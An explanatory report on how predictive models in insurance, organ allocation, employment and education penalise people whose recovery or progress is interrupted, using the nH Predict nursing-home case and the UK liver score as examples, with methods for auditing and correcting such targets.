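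The best-documented dispute over predicted recovery times concerns American nursing homes. Many older Americans receive Medicare, the public health insurance programme, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans must cover the same basic care as traditional Medicare, including up to 100 days of nursing-home rehabilitation for patients who need skilled care. Several insurers hired a company called naviHealth to manage this care, and it used a prediction tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

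As Ross and Herman describe it, a case manager enters a patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the person needs to reach the toilet. The software searches a database of six million past patients for similar people. It estimates the patient's mobility and mental capacity, the hours of therapy needed, the length of stay and a discharge date. Staff run it while the patient is in hospital and again when the patient arrives at the nursing home.

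In June 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. She lived alone and was allergic to pain medicine. A naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she still could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. She spent her life savings while she appealed. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

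*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, appears to describe the same case. The staff obtained a naviHealth document with a projection of 16.6 days, based on the experience of "similar patients", and the patient's lawyer said the denial came on day 17. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so the case is not evidence of how UnitedHealth used the tool.

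A later case did involve UnitedHealth's own insurer, UnitedHealthcare. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The tool predicted a 15-day stay. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, when staff still needed a hoist to move her. She went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000, and a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full.

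Former employees told Ross and Herman that the predicted date became a target after UnitedHealth bought the company. According to internal documents, case managers' goal for 2022 was to keep total days in nursing homes within 3% of the tool's projections. The goal for 2023 was less than 1%. Three former case managers said that missing the goal could lead to discipline or dismissal. A training document suggested replying "Why would this patient be any different?" to nurses who thought a patient was unsafe to leave.

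### Why an average makes a poor limit

Suppose ten patients with similar records need 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 20, 28 and 38 days of care. Their average is 16.6 days, the same as Walter's estimate. If an insurer stops paying for all of them after day 17, the three who need the longest care lose a total of 35 days. The other seven leave earlier and don't use their remaining days, so the group gets 131 days of care instead of the 166 it needs.

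The patients who take longest to be ready to leave will often be people with several conditions, each slowing recovery from the others, or people who must manage alone at home and so need to recover further first. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told Ross and Herman that a limit based on an average hurts the neediest most. She added that nobody can know at admission what will happen later, since patients' conditions often change suddenly. An infection in the second week can undo earlier progress and prolong recovery, just as restarts lengthen a degree.

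Even a database of six million patients may have no match for someone with an unusual set of illnesses. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics can combine in more than a million ways, which leaves an average of about six patients per combination, and common combinations will have thousands each. When there is no exact match, the software has to ignore some of the differences between patients, and those may be the ones that slow recovery.

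Predicted stays can also get shorter over time if stays cut off by earlier predictions are added to the database. If the ten patients' paid stays were added, their average would be 13.1 days. If that average were then used to stop payment after day 14 for ten identical patients, the next average would fall to 12, even though nobody had recovered any faster. Analysts should therefore treat a stay that ends because payment stopped as censored, not as a completed recovery. A naviHealth spokesperson said the database includes other Medicare Advantage members, which makes this feedback loop possible, but the company has not disclosed enough about the data to show whether it happened.

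The 1% goal was less strict for individual patients than a cut-off on the predicted day, because it applied to a case manager's patients as a group. Ten patients with projections totalling 100 days could stay 101 days in total. Quick recoveries would offset slow ones if projections were right on average. Even then, with stays as varied as those of the ten patients above, a case manager with 600 patients a year would exceed the 1% margin by chance in about one year in three. A manager whose patients were sicker than the tool accounted for would exceed it more often.

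According to the document that set the 2023 goal, the calculation included short stays, including those of patients who soon returned to hospital. A patient who deteriorated and went back after three days could therefore have helped a manager meet the goal, just as an early death lowers a hospital's average length of stay.

### What the insurer answers

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors make any decision to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool only helps families and staff anticipate what a patient will need. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% goal was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. In 2026 a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns the tool, told Becker's that doctors, not AI, decide what is medically necessary.

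These answers do not rule out what the former employees described. A doctor can make the final decision and still give great weight to a predicted date, especially if staff prepare the case with that date in mind. But several former employees thought the tool was useful for understanding patients' needs and objected only to how managers applied it. The accounts also come from a few people, some of whom left unhappily.

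There is a good case for shorter stays in general. Most people would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection, and some nursing homes used to keep patients longer than necessary because Medicare paid for it. The subcommittee's report cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients used less rehabilitation than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better. Most of that research used data from 2018 or earlier, and none tested nH Predict. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy.

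The report's most striking figures concern requests to start nursing home care rather than decisions to end it. UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not determine the outcomes, but a current and a former employee told Ross and Herman that staff had used it to screen requests until the summer of 2023.

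Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. Medicare's regulator told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone, and that a clinician must reassess the patient first.

### What the 90% figure counts

The "90% error rate" often reported for nH Predict comes from the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth. BenefitsPRO (2023) explains that it is the share of denials reversed among those that patients appealed to federal administrative law judges. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the alleged 90% describes a small group of contested decisions and does not measure how often the tool's predictions were wrong.

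If the 0.2% referred to denials, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 0.18% to nearly 100%. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or die first.

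Reviewing a sample of all denials gives a better estimate of the error rate than counting successful appeals. According to the subcommittee's report, federal inspectors reviewed requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's rules. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that patients appealed about 12% of refused requests in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. The years and methods differ, but the gap suggests how far appeal results can overstate the error rate. Neither figure is specific to nH Predict.

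Even a correct reversal rate would not measure forecast accuracy. The insurer would be wrong to stop paying for Millam on day 18 even if the tool correctly predicted that most people like her leave within 15 days.

### Where the lawsuit stands

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit that accuses UnitedHealth of using nH Predict in place of doctors.

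In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage, so that hardly anyone could finish. The judge had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish any of them.

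The remaining claims depend on a promise in UnitedHealthcare's insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. Either side could therefore win by proving whether software or doctors made those decisions, regardless of how accurate the software's forecasts were, including for people with several illnesses.

In March 2026, the District Court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017 on the development and use of nH Predict, expected savings on nursing care, staff evaluations and oversight by the company's AI review board. The magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines, and left open whether nH Predict decides coverage. Without the data, the plaintiffs' experts will find it harder to test how well the tool predicts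 for different kinds of patient, unless the company's own documents include such tests. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial documents* reports that the company got an extra month to comply.

In the summer of 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add the filed-rate defence, which limits lawsuits that challenge prices set under a regulator's authority. The plaintiffs argued that the request came more than a year too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The magistrate judge granted it on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). She also asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps, so the deadlines that Elkins (2026) set in May in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* may slip. Under that order, the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask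 for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case had to be ready for trial in December 2027.

### Five years of a new liver

A short horizon can also hurt people who have had no interruption. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates donated organs in the UK, has used a Transplant Benefit Score to help decide who is offered a liver. The score is the time a patient is expected to live with the transplant minus the time they are expected to live without it, counting only the next five years.

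Maya and Leonard are imaginary patients waiting for the same liver.

| | Maya, 28 | Leonard, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Benefit within five years | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 26 | 10 |

Leonard gets the liver. Even if a transplant guaranteed Maya the full five years, her benefit could not exceed 2.0, because she would probably live three of those years without one. The score counts only the first five years, which leaves out most of what she would gain, so it mainly reflects how soon each patient would die without a transplant.

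In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), Attia and colleagues modelled the effect of age and found that the score gave younger patients lower priority than similarly ill older ones. Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the five-year limit in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024). The score was still in use when they wrote in late 2024.

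Giving Leonard priority is defensible because he is likely to die sooner, and Maya may live long enough to be offered another liver. That defence weakens if other patients keep overtaking her. Counting every future year would instead almost always put older people behind younger ones. It would also need forecasts over decades, which are much less reliable than five-year forecasts.

### Returning to work and relapsing

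Insurers and employers often judge working-age people's recovery by how soon they return to work. Commercial guidelines list an expected number of days off for each diagnosis and type of job, and an insurer can use them to ask why someone is still away. Like a predicted discharge date, this number is a poor limit for someone with several conditions.

Relapse is harder to handle because a model that predicts time to first return to work doesn't count later absences. In a hypothetical example, Omar and Petra both take leave for depression. Omar returns after 30 days, relapses a month later and is off for another 90. Petra returns after 60 days and stays well. By that measure, Omar has the better outcome, even though he misses 120 days of work over the year, twice as many as Petra.

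Relapses like Omar's are common enough to matter. In *Managing Work Disability* (1995), Richard Butler, William Johnson and Marjorie Baldwin found that most Ontario workers with permanent injuries went back to work, but around 60% of those who did were later absent again because of the same injury. The figure is probably lower for injuries that heal completely. In *Recurrence of Sickness Absence due to Common Mental Disorders* (2011), Petra Koopmans and colleagues followed 9,904 Dutch employees who had been off work with conditions such as depression and anxiety. About 19% had another such absence, typically 10 or 11 months after returning, so a six-month follow-up would have missed most of the relapses. Both studies test first return to work as a measure of recovery, but neither tests software that predicts first return, and there is little public evidence on how often insurers' models do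 so.

Returning to work early is not necessarily harmful. In a Finnish trial with 63 workers who had muscle or joint pain, Eira Viikari-Juntura and colleagues (2012) compared part-time with full-time sick leave. People on part-time leave took a median of 12 days to return to their regular work for at least four weeks, compared with 20 days for those on full-time leave, and had fewer days of sickness absence over the following year. The trial was small and excluded the most severe cases, but its four-week requirement meant that a return followed by an early relapse did not count as a success.

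Measuring only the first return also hides the value of help that comes afterwards. Iris Arends and colleagues (2014) tested such help with 158 Dutch workers returning after a mental illness. Occupational doctors guided one group through problems at work, while the other group received the usual care. Half of the guided group had relapsed by about 12 months, whereas half of the usual-care group had relapsed by about eight. An insurer that measured only the time to the first day back would not record this benefit.

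## How can an auditor tell that a target or a test penalises interruptions?

An insurer that records only the first day back at work has no data on relapses like Omar's. To find this kind of fault, an auditor needs each person's whole timeline, not just the date the model uses. The table lists six steps in order.

| Step | Data needed | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild timelines and mark interruptions | Dates of starting, stopping, returning and finishing | Absences that appear only as blanks, zeros or second registrations |
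| 2. Plot outcome rates by group over many horizons | Outcomes followed well past the system's own window | A large difference at that window which mostly closes later |
| 3. Recompute labels on the active clock | Length of each absence | Many 0s that become 1s or unknowns |
| 4. Compare how records end | End dates and reasons | One group's records stopping early more often, or for different reasons |
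| 5. Check calibration by group at several horizons | The model's predicted probabilities | Predictions that are too low for people with interruptions |
| 6. Test pairs of records that differ only in a gap | Access to the model, but no outcomes | A gap that lowers scores more than a similar edit without one |

### Does the difference close?

Suppose Ruth's college audits 1,000 students who were still enrolled at the end of their second year. At that point 200 took an approved year of leave and 800 carried on. The auditor should identify the interrupted students from their leave forms, not from their return, because a group of only returners would look more successful than leave-takers as a whole. Starting at the end of the second year also excludes early dropouts, who never had the chance to take this leave.

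| Years since enrolment | Finished, carried on | Finished, took leave | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 4% | 66 |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 6 | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| 8 | 85% | 78% | 7 |

The difference shrinks from 66 points to 7, so the four-year label mostly records delay. If it had stayed near 66, that would have meant most leave-takers never finished. This step only works for students who enrolled at least eight years ago, and the college's rules on leave may have changed since then.

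In the third step, the auditor stops each leave-taker's clock for the approved year and restarts it when that year ends, whether or not the student has returned. Five calendar years then count as four active ones, and the share of leave-takers who finish within four years rises from 4% to 60%. This changes 112 labels from 0 to 1, so about a quarter of the college's 432 recorded failures were students who finished within four active years. The remaining 10-point gap between leave-takers and other students has some other cause, such as care that continued after the leave or students who never came back.

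Some labels become unknown instead. Dev had completed only three years' worth of study when his college's records ended, so the auditor can't tell whether he would have finished within four. The auditor should also repeat the count with a narrow and a broad definition of interruption. A result that holds only if a year of travelling is subtracted from the total time is much weaker than one that holds when only documented illness is subtracted.

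### How records end

In the fourth step, the auditor compares the share of each group whose records stop before the outcome, plotting censoring and competing events separately. Groups with similar totals can have different reasons for leaving, which can cause errors in different directions. The most direct way to learn the reasons is to trace a sample of the people who left, as researchers did at the African HIV clinic.

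This step is worth taking even with a published model, because analysts often mishandle competing events. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of 100 publications in which nearly half used Kaplan–Meier estimates where competing events were present. A third of those overstated the risk by more than 10%. Jeanselme and colleagues also proved that the difference between two groups' average relative errors equals the difference in how often a competing event comes first among people who would otherwise have had the outcome. For the two groups of employees whose errors were 8% and 32%, the difference is 24 percentage points. An auditor with the training data can check for such a difference by fitting the model twice, once with competing events modelled and once with them censored, and comparing how much each group's predictions change.

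### Are the probabilities right for each group?

A model is calibrated for a group if, among the members to whom it gives a 60% chance, about 60% have the outcome. Censoring complicates the check because some outcomes are unknown. Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, sort each group's predictions for a chosen date into ten bins and use a Kaplan–Meier estimate as the observed rate in each. If *p* is the average prediction in a bin, *K* the Kaplan–Meier estimate and *n* the number of people, the bin contributes

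(*K* − *p*)² × *n* / (*p*(1 − *p*))

to a total, and a large total means poor calibration. The model passes if no group's total is significantly large. It also passes if its errors are similar across groups, so a model that is equally wrong about everyone counts as fair.

This test is less likely to detect errors in small groups, and people with interruptions are usually a small group. Suppose a model predicts 0.4 where the observed rate is 0.5. A bin of 20 people adds 0.8 to the total, and a bin of 200 adds 8.3. Ten such bins total about 8 for a group of 200 and 83 for a group of 2,000. The usual cut-off is between 15 and 19, so the model passes for the small group and fails for the large one, even though its error is the same for both. The auditor should report the size of the error and its margin of uncertainty, not just whether the model passed.

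Checking several dates matters because an interruption changes a person's hazard only for a while. The Cox model, the most widely used survival model, assumes in its standard form that one group's hazard is a constant multiple of another's. But a leave-taker's hazard of graduating is zero during the leave and may be normal afterwards. A Cox model tends to average the two, so it predicts too many early completions for leave-takers and too few later ones. At some date in between, its predictions may look well calibrated.

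### Pairs of records that differ only in a gap

In the last step, the auditor gives the model two versions of the same record, one with a gap and one without, and compares the scores. Earlier tests of this kind found that some language models marked CVs down for gaps. The difficult part is making the two versions equivalent.

An auditor can't add a gap to a CV without changing something else. A candidate who left education in 2012 and has worked ever since has 14 years of experience in 2026. If the auditor inserts a two-year gap and leaves the other dates alone, she has 12, so the test measures the combined effect of the gap and the lost experience. Moving the end of her education back to 2010 keeps her experience at 14 years but makes her look two years older. Running both versions helps to separate these effects. The auditor should also vary when the gap falls, because a gap that ended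 five years ago only interrupts her work history, while a current one also means she hasn't worked recently.

Chen and Xiao measured how often a change of presentation altered a model's choice between candidates, and their method is a good way to check that CVs are equivalent. They decided each invented candidate's skills, tasks and years of experience before writing any CVs. They then produced five versions of each CV and put every version through the same set of checks, which rejected any that lost a required fact, gained an unsupported skill or revealed how strong the candidate was meant to be. Of 510 versions, 505 passed. If two candidates were meant to be equally good, their relevant skills, relevant tasks and years of experience also had to match exactly. The model under test scored each CV on its own, so the order of the candidates could not affect the result.

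For a gap test, the checks would have to allow only the intended change in dates. The auditor also needs a control edit, such as splitting one job into two with no break between them, to separate the effect of the gap from that of the editing. If adding the gap lowers the average score by five points and the control edit lowers it by two, the gap itself accounts for about three.

An auditor needs more pairs to detect a smaller penalty. If the difference in scores typically varies by 10 points from pair to pair, 20 pairs give a good chance of detecting a penalty of six points or more. Detecting a two-point penalty takes about 200 pairs.

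Chen and Xiao's results also show why a stable score is not enough. Two simple keyword-matching programs changed only 4–5% of their decisions when the presentation changed, but they gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time. A system can pass a gap test because it uses little of the CV, so the auditor should include some pairs in which one candidate is clearly better.

An auditor needs to take the same care with a model that scores tabular data. Changing the field for career breaks but not those for tenure and last employment date would describe a person who could not exist. To find out how much the other fields reveal about gaps, an auditor could adapt a test from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, which trains a second model to predict a protected characteristic from the inputs, and have that model predict who has had a gap instead. On the usual scale,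 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A high result means that the scoring model could identify who had a gap, and the paired test then shows whether it scores them lower for it.

### Measuring rankings across groups

When places are scarce, a person's rank matters more than their exact predicted probability. *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (2022) argues that a model should be about equally accurate for different age groups, rather than give them similar average predictions. If people who take breaks do finish later, the model should likewise be about equally accurate for people with and without breaks, even if its average predictions for the two groups differ.

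Sonabend and colleagues tested whether eight standard survival measures can detect when a model performs worse for one group. In 29 published datasets, they damaged one group's data, either by shuffling the inputs of up to 90% of its members or by removing members. They trained a model on each dataset and compared its performance for the two groups. Five measures responded clearly to both kinds of damage: two versions of the concordance index, two measures of error in the predicted probabilities, and one that compares the predicted number of events with the actual number. A measure of whether the predicted survival curves have the right overall distribution did not respond reliably to either.

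Because neither kind of damage altered the recorded times, the experiment shows that these measures can detect poor or missing data about a group, but not that they can detect delays built into the target. Sonabend and colleagues suggest testing biases that begin after a certain point in time, which would be more like an interruption.

Zhang and Weiss proposed a ranking measure called concordance imparity. For each group, it calculates the share of comparable pairs involving a member of that group that the model orders correctly. The imparity is the largest difference in this share between any two groups. This measure can miss a serious fault, as an example with six imaginary trainees shows.

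| Trainee | Finished after (months) | Months away | Active months | Faulty model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Boris | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Cora | 19 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Dina | 14 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Emil | 16 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Faith | 21 | 5 | 16 | 6 |

The faulty model ranks everyone without a break ahead of everyone with one. It orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly by elapsed time, so its concordance index is 0.87, which most developers would consider good. Its two mistakes are placing Cora ahead of Dina and Emil, who both finished before her. These are the only pairs in which someone who had taken a break finished before someone who had not. Concordance imparity is zero, because every pair with one person from each group counts equally towards both groups' results.

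The cross-group concordance index, or xCI, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, separates these cases. For groups *a* and *b*,

xCI(*a*, *b*) = P(*i* ranks ahead of *j* | *i* has the outcome first, *i* is in *a*, *j* is in *b*).

In the example, the index is 7 out of 7 for pairs in which the person without a break finished first, and 0 out of 2 for pairs in which the person with a break did. Wang and colleagues proved that the ordinary index is an average of these two values and the two within-group values, each weighted by its share of the comparable pairs. People with interruptions rarely finish first by the calendar, so the pairs in which they do have little weight.

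#### What the index found in medical models

Wang and colleagues applied the index to models that predict who will have a stroke within ten years, using data on Black and White participants in three American studies. They also tested PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk, on the records of about 20,000 patients. The table compares Black participants (group *a*) with White participants (group *b*), and men (group *a*) with women (group *b*).

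| Model | Both in *a* | Both in *b* | *a* had the event first | *b* had the event first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, Cox model | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| Stroke, random survival forest | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.829 | 0.602 |
| Stroke, accelerated failure time model | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.570 |
| PREVENT, all cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |

The stroke models were about equally accurate within each racial group but much less accurate when a White participant had a stroke before a Black one. In those pairs, the weakest model did only slightly better than guessing. PREVENT ranked women against other women more accurately than men against other men, but was less accurate when a woman fell ill before a man. That last difference was small, and Wang and colleagues conclude that PREVENT has no substantial cross-group problem.

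A difference between the two directions is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model is unfair. Suppose a model's only input is which group each person belongs to, and members of *a* have the event first in 80% of mixed pairs. The most accurate ranking puts *a* first every time, so it is right in all the pairs where *a* came first and wrong in all the others. Better information about individuals narrows the difference. Raising every score in one group adds no information, and it improves accuracy in one direction only by reducing it in the other.

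Wang and colleagues correct for censoring with weights calculated separately for each group, but these weights do not account for informative censoring within a group.

### Tracing a difference to its causes

Two groups can have the same outcomes for opposite reasons. In *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, Plečko (2026) divides the difference in survival at time *t*, P(*T* > *t* | group 1) − P(*T* > *t* | group 0), into three parts. The indirect part passes through things that group membership may affect, such as how ill someone is on arrival. The spurious part comes from characteristics that are correlated with group membership but not caused by it, such as age. The direct part is the remainder. Repeating the calculation at many values of *t* shows how each part grows or shrinks over time.

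Plečko applied this to 249,958 patients admitted to intensive care in Australia between January 2023 and July 2024, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. Non-Indigenous patients had a survival advantage that grew for the first three weeks and then shrank, and after 80 days the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The parts of that difference remained large but offset each other, so an auditor who compared only survival at 180 days would have missed them. Indigenous patients arrived with more acute and chronic illness, which lowered their survival by almost three percentage points at 50 days and by more later, while their younger average age and the direct part raised it.

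An auditor could use the same method to estimate how much of a difference between women's and men's completion times comes from breaks. But the indirect part would also include anything else that differs between the sexes and affects completion, such as choice of subject. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, show how to divide the indirect part further. They tested language and image models on 60,884 synthetic CVs and separated the influence of sex or race through education and experience from its influence through name and address. In six of 120 tests, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, leaving almost no overall difference.

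Yu and colleagues class years of experience as a potentially legitimate reason for a difference. If a woman scores lower because she lost two years of experience while caring for someone, that difference would therefore count as potentially legitimate. They say that other classifications are possible, and an auditor concerned with interruptions would need one. The auditor would also need different data, because Yu and colleagues model their candidates on people currently in work, which leaves out anyone on a break.

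Plečko's method relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both group membership and illness, for example, or both illness and survival. Plečko acknowledges that living in a remote area could be such a factor. The method also assumes that censoring is unrelated to survival once the recorded characteristics are taken into account. If they are still related, the analyst has to assume how strongly and check whether the result holds across several values. The method also treats each person's characteristics as fixed, so it can't yet properly represent an interruption that starts and ends during the period being measured.

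### When the recorded time is the problem

Most of these measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If a college wants to measure ability but records elapsed time, a model can pass them all and still penalise interruptions.

Suppose a second model predicts each trainee's finishing month exactly. Its ranking is perfect for every kind of pair when scored by elapsed time. The last column of the table shows how the same ranking scores by active months.

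| Pairs | Faulty model, elapsed time | Exact model, elapsed time | Exact model, active time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Same group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person without a break finished first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person with a break finished first | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Dina needed nine months of study, fewer than anyone else, but the exact model ranks her third. An auditor could not tell this from the middle column.

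The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. Suppose the college's model accepts 90% of students labelled 1 and 10% of those labelled 0, both among leave-takers and among everyone else. It then passes a common fairness test, which requires equal error rates for the two groups. But 112 of the 192 leave-takers labelled 0 finished within four active years. If the model accepts 10% of those 112 as well, it accepts only 15% of all leave-takers who finished within four active years, compared with 90% of the other students who did.

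*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews et al., 2024) calls this proxy label bias. Its example is a firm that predicts performance reviews to find good employees. If the reviews are biased against a group, a model that reproduces them can pass a fairness test because the test uses the same reviews. The paper reports this problem in 69% of the standard datasets that fairness researchers use. In 61%, it occurred together with two other problems: outcomes were missing for people who had been turned away, and the institution's own policies, such as the interest rate on a loan, affected the outcome.

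They propose stating how the recorded outcome might be wrong, setting a limit on how wrong it could be, and calculating the range of possible results. In the college's case, an auditor might know that 112 of the 0s should be 1s but not which ones. The model accepted about 19 of the 192 students labelled 0. If all 19 were among the 112, the true acceptance rate for successful leave-takers would be 22%, and if none were, it would be 6%. Both figures are far below 90%, so the conclusion here doesn't depend on which labels are wrong, though in other cases it often will. Fawkes and colleagues found that realistic errors in the data could make the range too wide to be useful, especially for measures that rely heavily on the recorded outcome. Comparing acceptance rates alone was the most robust test because it doesn't use the outcome.

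An auditor can plot many horizons, recompute labels and test paired records without assuming that the original label is correct. Calibration and ranking measures are informative about ability only if the auditor recalculates them using active time.

### Missing reasons and small groups

Few institutions record why someone was away, and an auditor who guesses the reason will usually underestimate the penalty. Suppose 40% of carers and 70% of other people finish on time. If 60% of the people the auditor labels as carers are carers, and 10% of the people labelled as non-carers are too, the two groups' rates will appear to be 52% and 67%. The measured difference is 15 points, half the true one. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) proves that this error can grow with both the number of wrong guesses and the size of the true difference.

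An auditor may also learn the reasons for an interruption too late. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025) studied 5.3 million American patients whose race was eventually recorded and found that the recording was delayed for 73% of them. In Arkansas, a check at the end of the first quarter of 2018 would have found almost no difference in the rate of diagnosed high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. With three more years of data on race, the difference for that quarter was more than five percentage points. Estimating race from names and addresses did not reliably correct such errors. A college that learns of a student's illness only when she applies to return would have a similar problem, and it would never learn why other students did not return.

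Some people would also rather keep their reasons for taking leave private. An auditor needs only dates for the first three steps, and staff who already hold the reasons can sort them into a few broad categories before handing over the data. Some of these groups may still be very small. With 200 leave-takers, a completion rate of 60% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, but if only 15 of them were ill, the same rate for that group has a margin of about 25 points. Combining data from several years or colleges would narrow the margin, provided they treated leave in much the same way.

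## How can the target be corrected, and at what cost?

A system can penalise interruptions because it measures time the wrong way, follows people for too short a period, miscodes events or allocates help poorly. The remedy depends on the fault. For example, a college that records elapsed time when it wants to know about ability needs to measure time differently, and reweighting will not fix this.

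### Counting active time

The most direct correction gives everyone the same amount of time in which they could pursue the outcome. Tom and Ines both have a hazard of 0.25 a month while searching, but over seven calendar months Tom scores 0.83 and Ines scores 0.63 because she spends three of those months on a care break. If the training company instead follows each person for seven months of searching, it follows Ines until month ten, and both score 1 − exp(−0.25 × 7) = 0.83. Karl, who has no interruption and a hazard of one in seven a month, still scores 0.63, so the company can now tell him apart from Ines.

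Stopping the clock over-corrects for a slowdown. If Ines had searched at half her usual rate for those three months and the company ignored them, her search would count as 8.5 months and she would score 0.88, which is higher than Tom. Counting each slow month as half a month brings her back to 0.83, but somebody has to estimate that fraction. A college has an official figure for a student registered half-time, but nobody has one for a student whose illness leaves her two good days in some weeks and five in others.

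Counting only active months corrects too little when an absence forces someone to repeat earlier work. A candidate for a professional licence whose first examination pass expired while she was away has a 0.86 chance of passing both examinations within seven active months of her return, compared with 0.97 for someone who needs only the second. She would need nearly 11 active months to reach 0.97. The licensing body could fix this more simply by extending the pass by the length of her absence.

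The clock also has to restart at some point for people who never come back. Suppose 30 of the college's 200 leave-takers never returned. If their clocks stay stopped, the college has to treat them as censored after two years, and 71% of leave-takers appear to finish within four active years. If every clock restarts when the approved leave ends, the 30 count as not having finished, and the figure is 60%.

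### Allowing more time

Lengthening the window does not require a record of who was away, so the training company would not have to ask Ines about her mother. If it allowed ten calendar months instead of seven, Tom would score 0.92, Ines 0.83 and Karl 0.76. All three would pass the old cut-off of 0.7, but a cut-off of 0.8 would exclude Karl. Ines would still rank below Tom, so he would get the place if only one were left.

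Another option is to predict whether the outcome will ever happen. A cure model does this by splitting the survival function into two parts:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − π) + π*S*₁(*t*).

Here π is the probability that the outcome eventually happens, and *S*₁(*t*) is the survival function among people for whom it does. The name comes from cancer research, where the event is a relapse and the people who never have one are cured.

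In the college's audit, 85% of students who took no leave and 78% of those who took leave had finished after eight years. If those figures are final, they are the two groups' values of π, the probability of ever finishing. Among eventual finishers, 82% of those who took no leave and 5% of those who took leave had finished by year four. The four-year label depends on both shares, and multiplying them gives completion rates of 70% and 4%. A college that wants to admit people who will complete the course should rank them by π and ignore *S*₁, which describes how long finishers take.

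Edward Tong, Christophe Mues and Lyn Thomas tested a cure model on British personal loans in *Mixture cure models in credit scoring* (2012). The model ranked borrowers about as well as a Cox model and a standard yes-or-no model. Modelling whether borrowers default separately from when they default therefore lost little accuracy, though the study did not look at borrowers whose income had been interrupted.

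A cure model needs follow-up that continues until hardly anyone else is finishing. After five years, 40% of the college's leave-takers had no degree, and almost half of those students finished in the next three years. The data up to year five could not show whether they were slow or would never finish. If a cure model had been fitted then, its estimate of how many would never finish would have depended heavily on the shape the analyst assumed for *S*₁.

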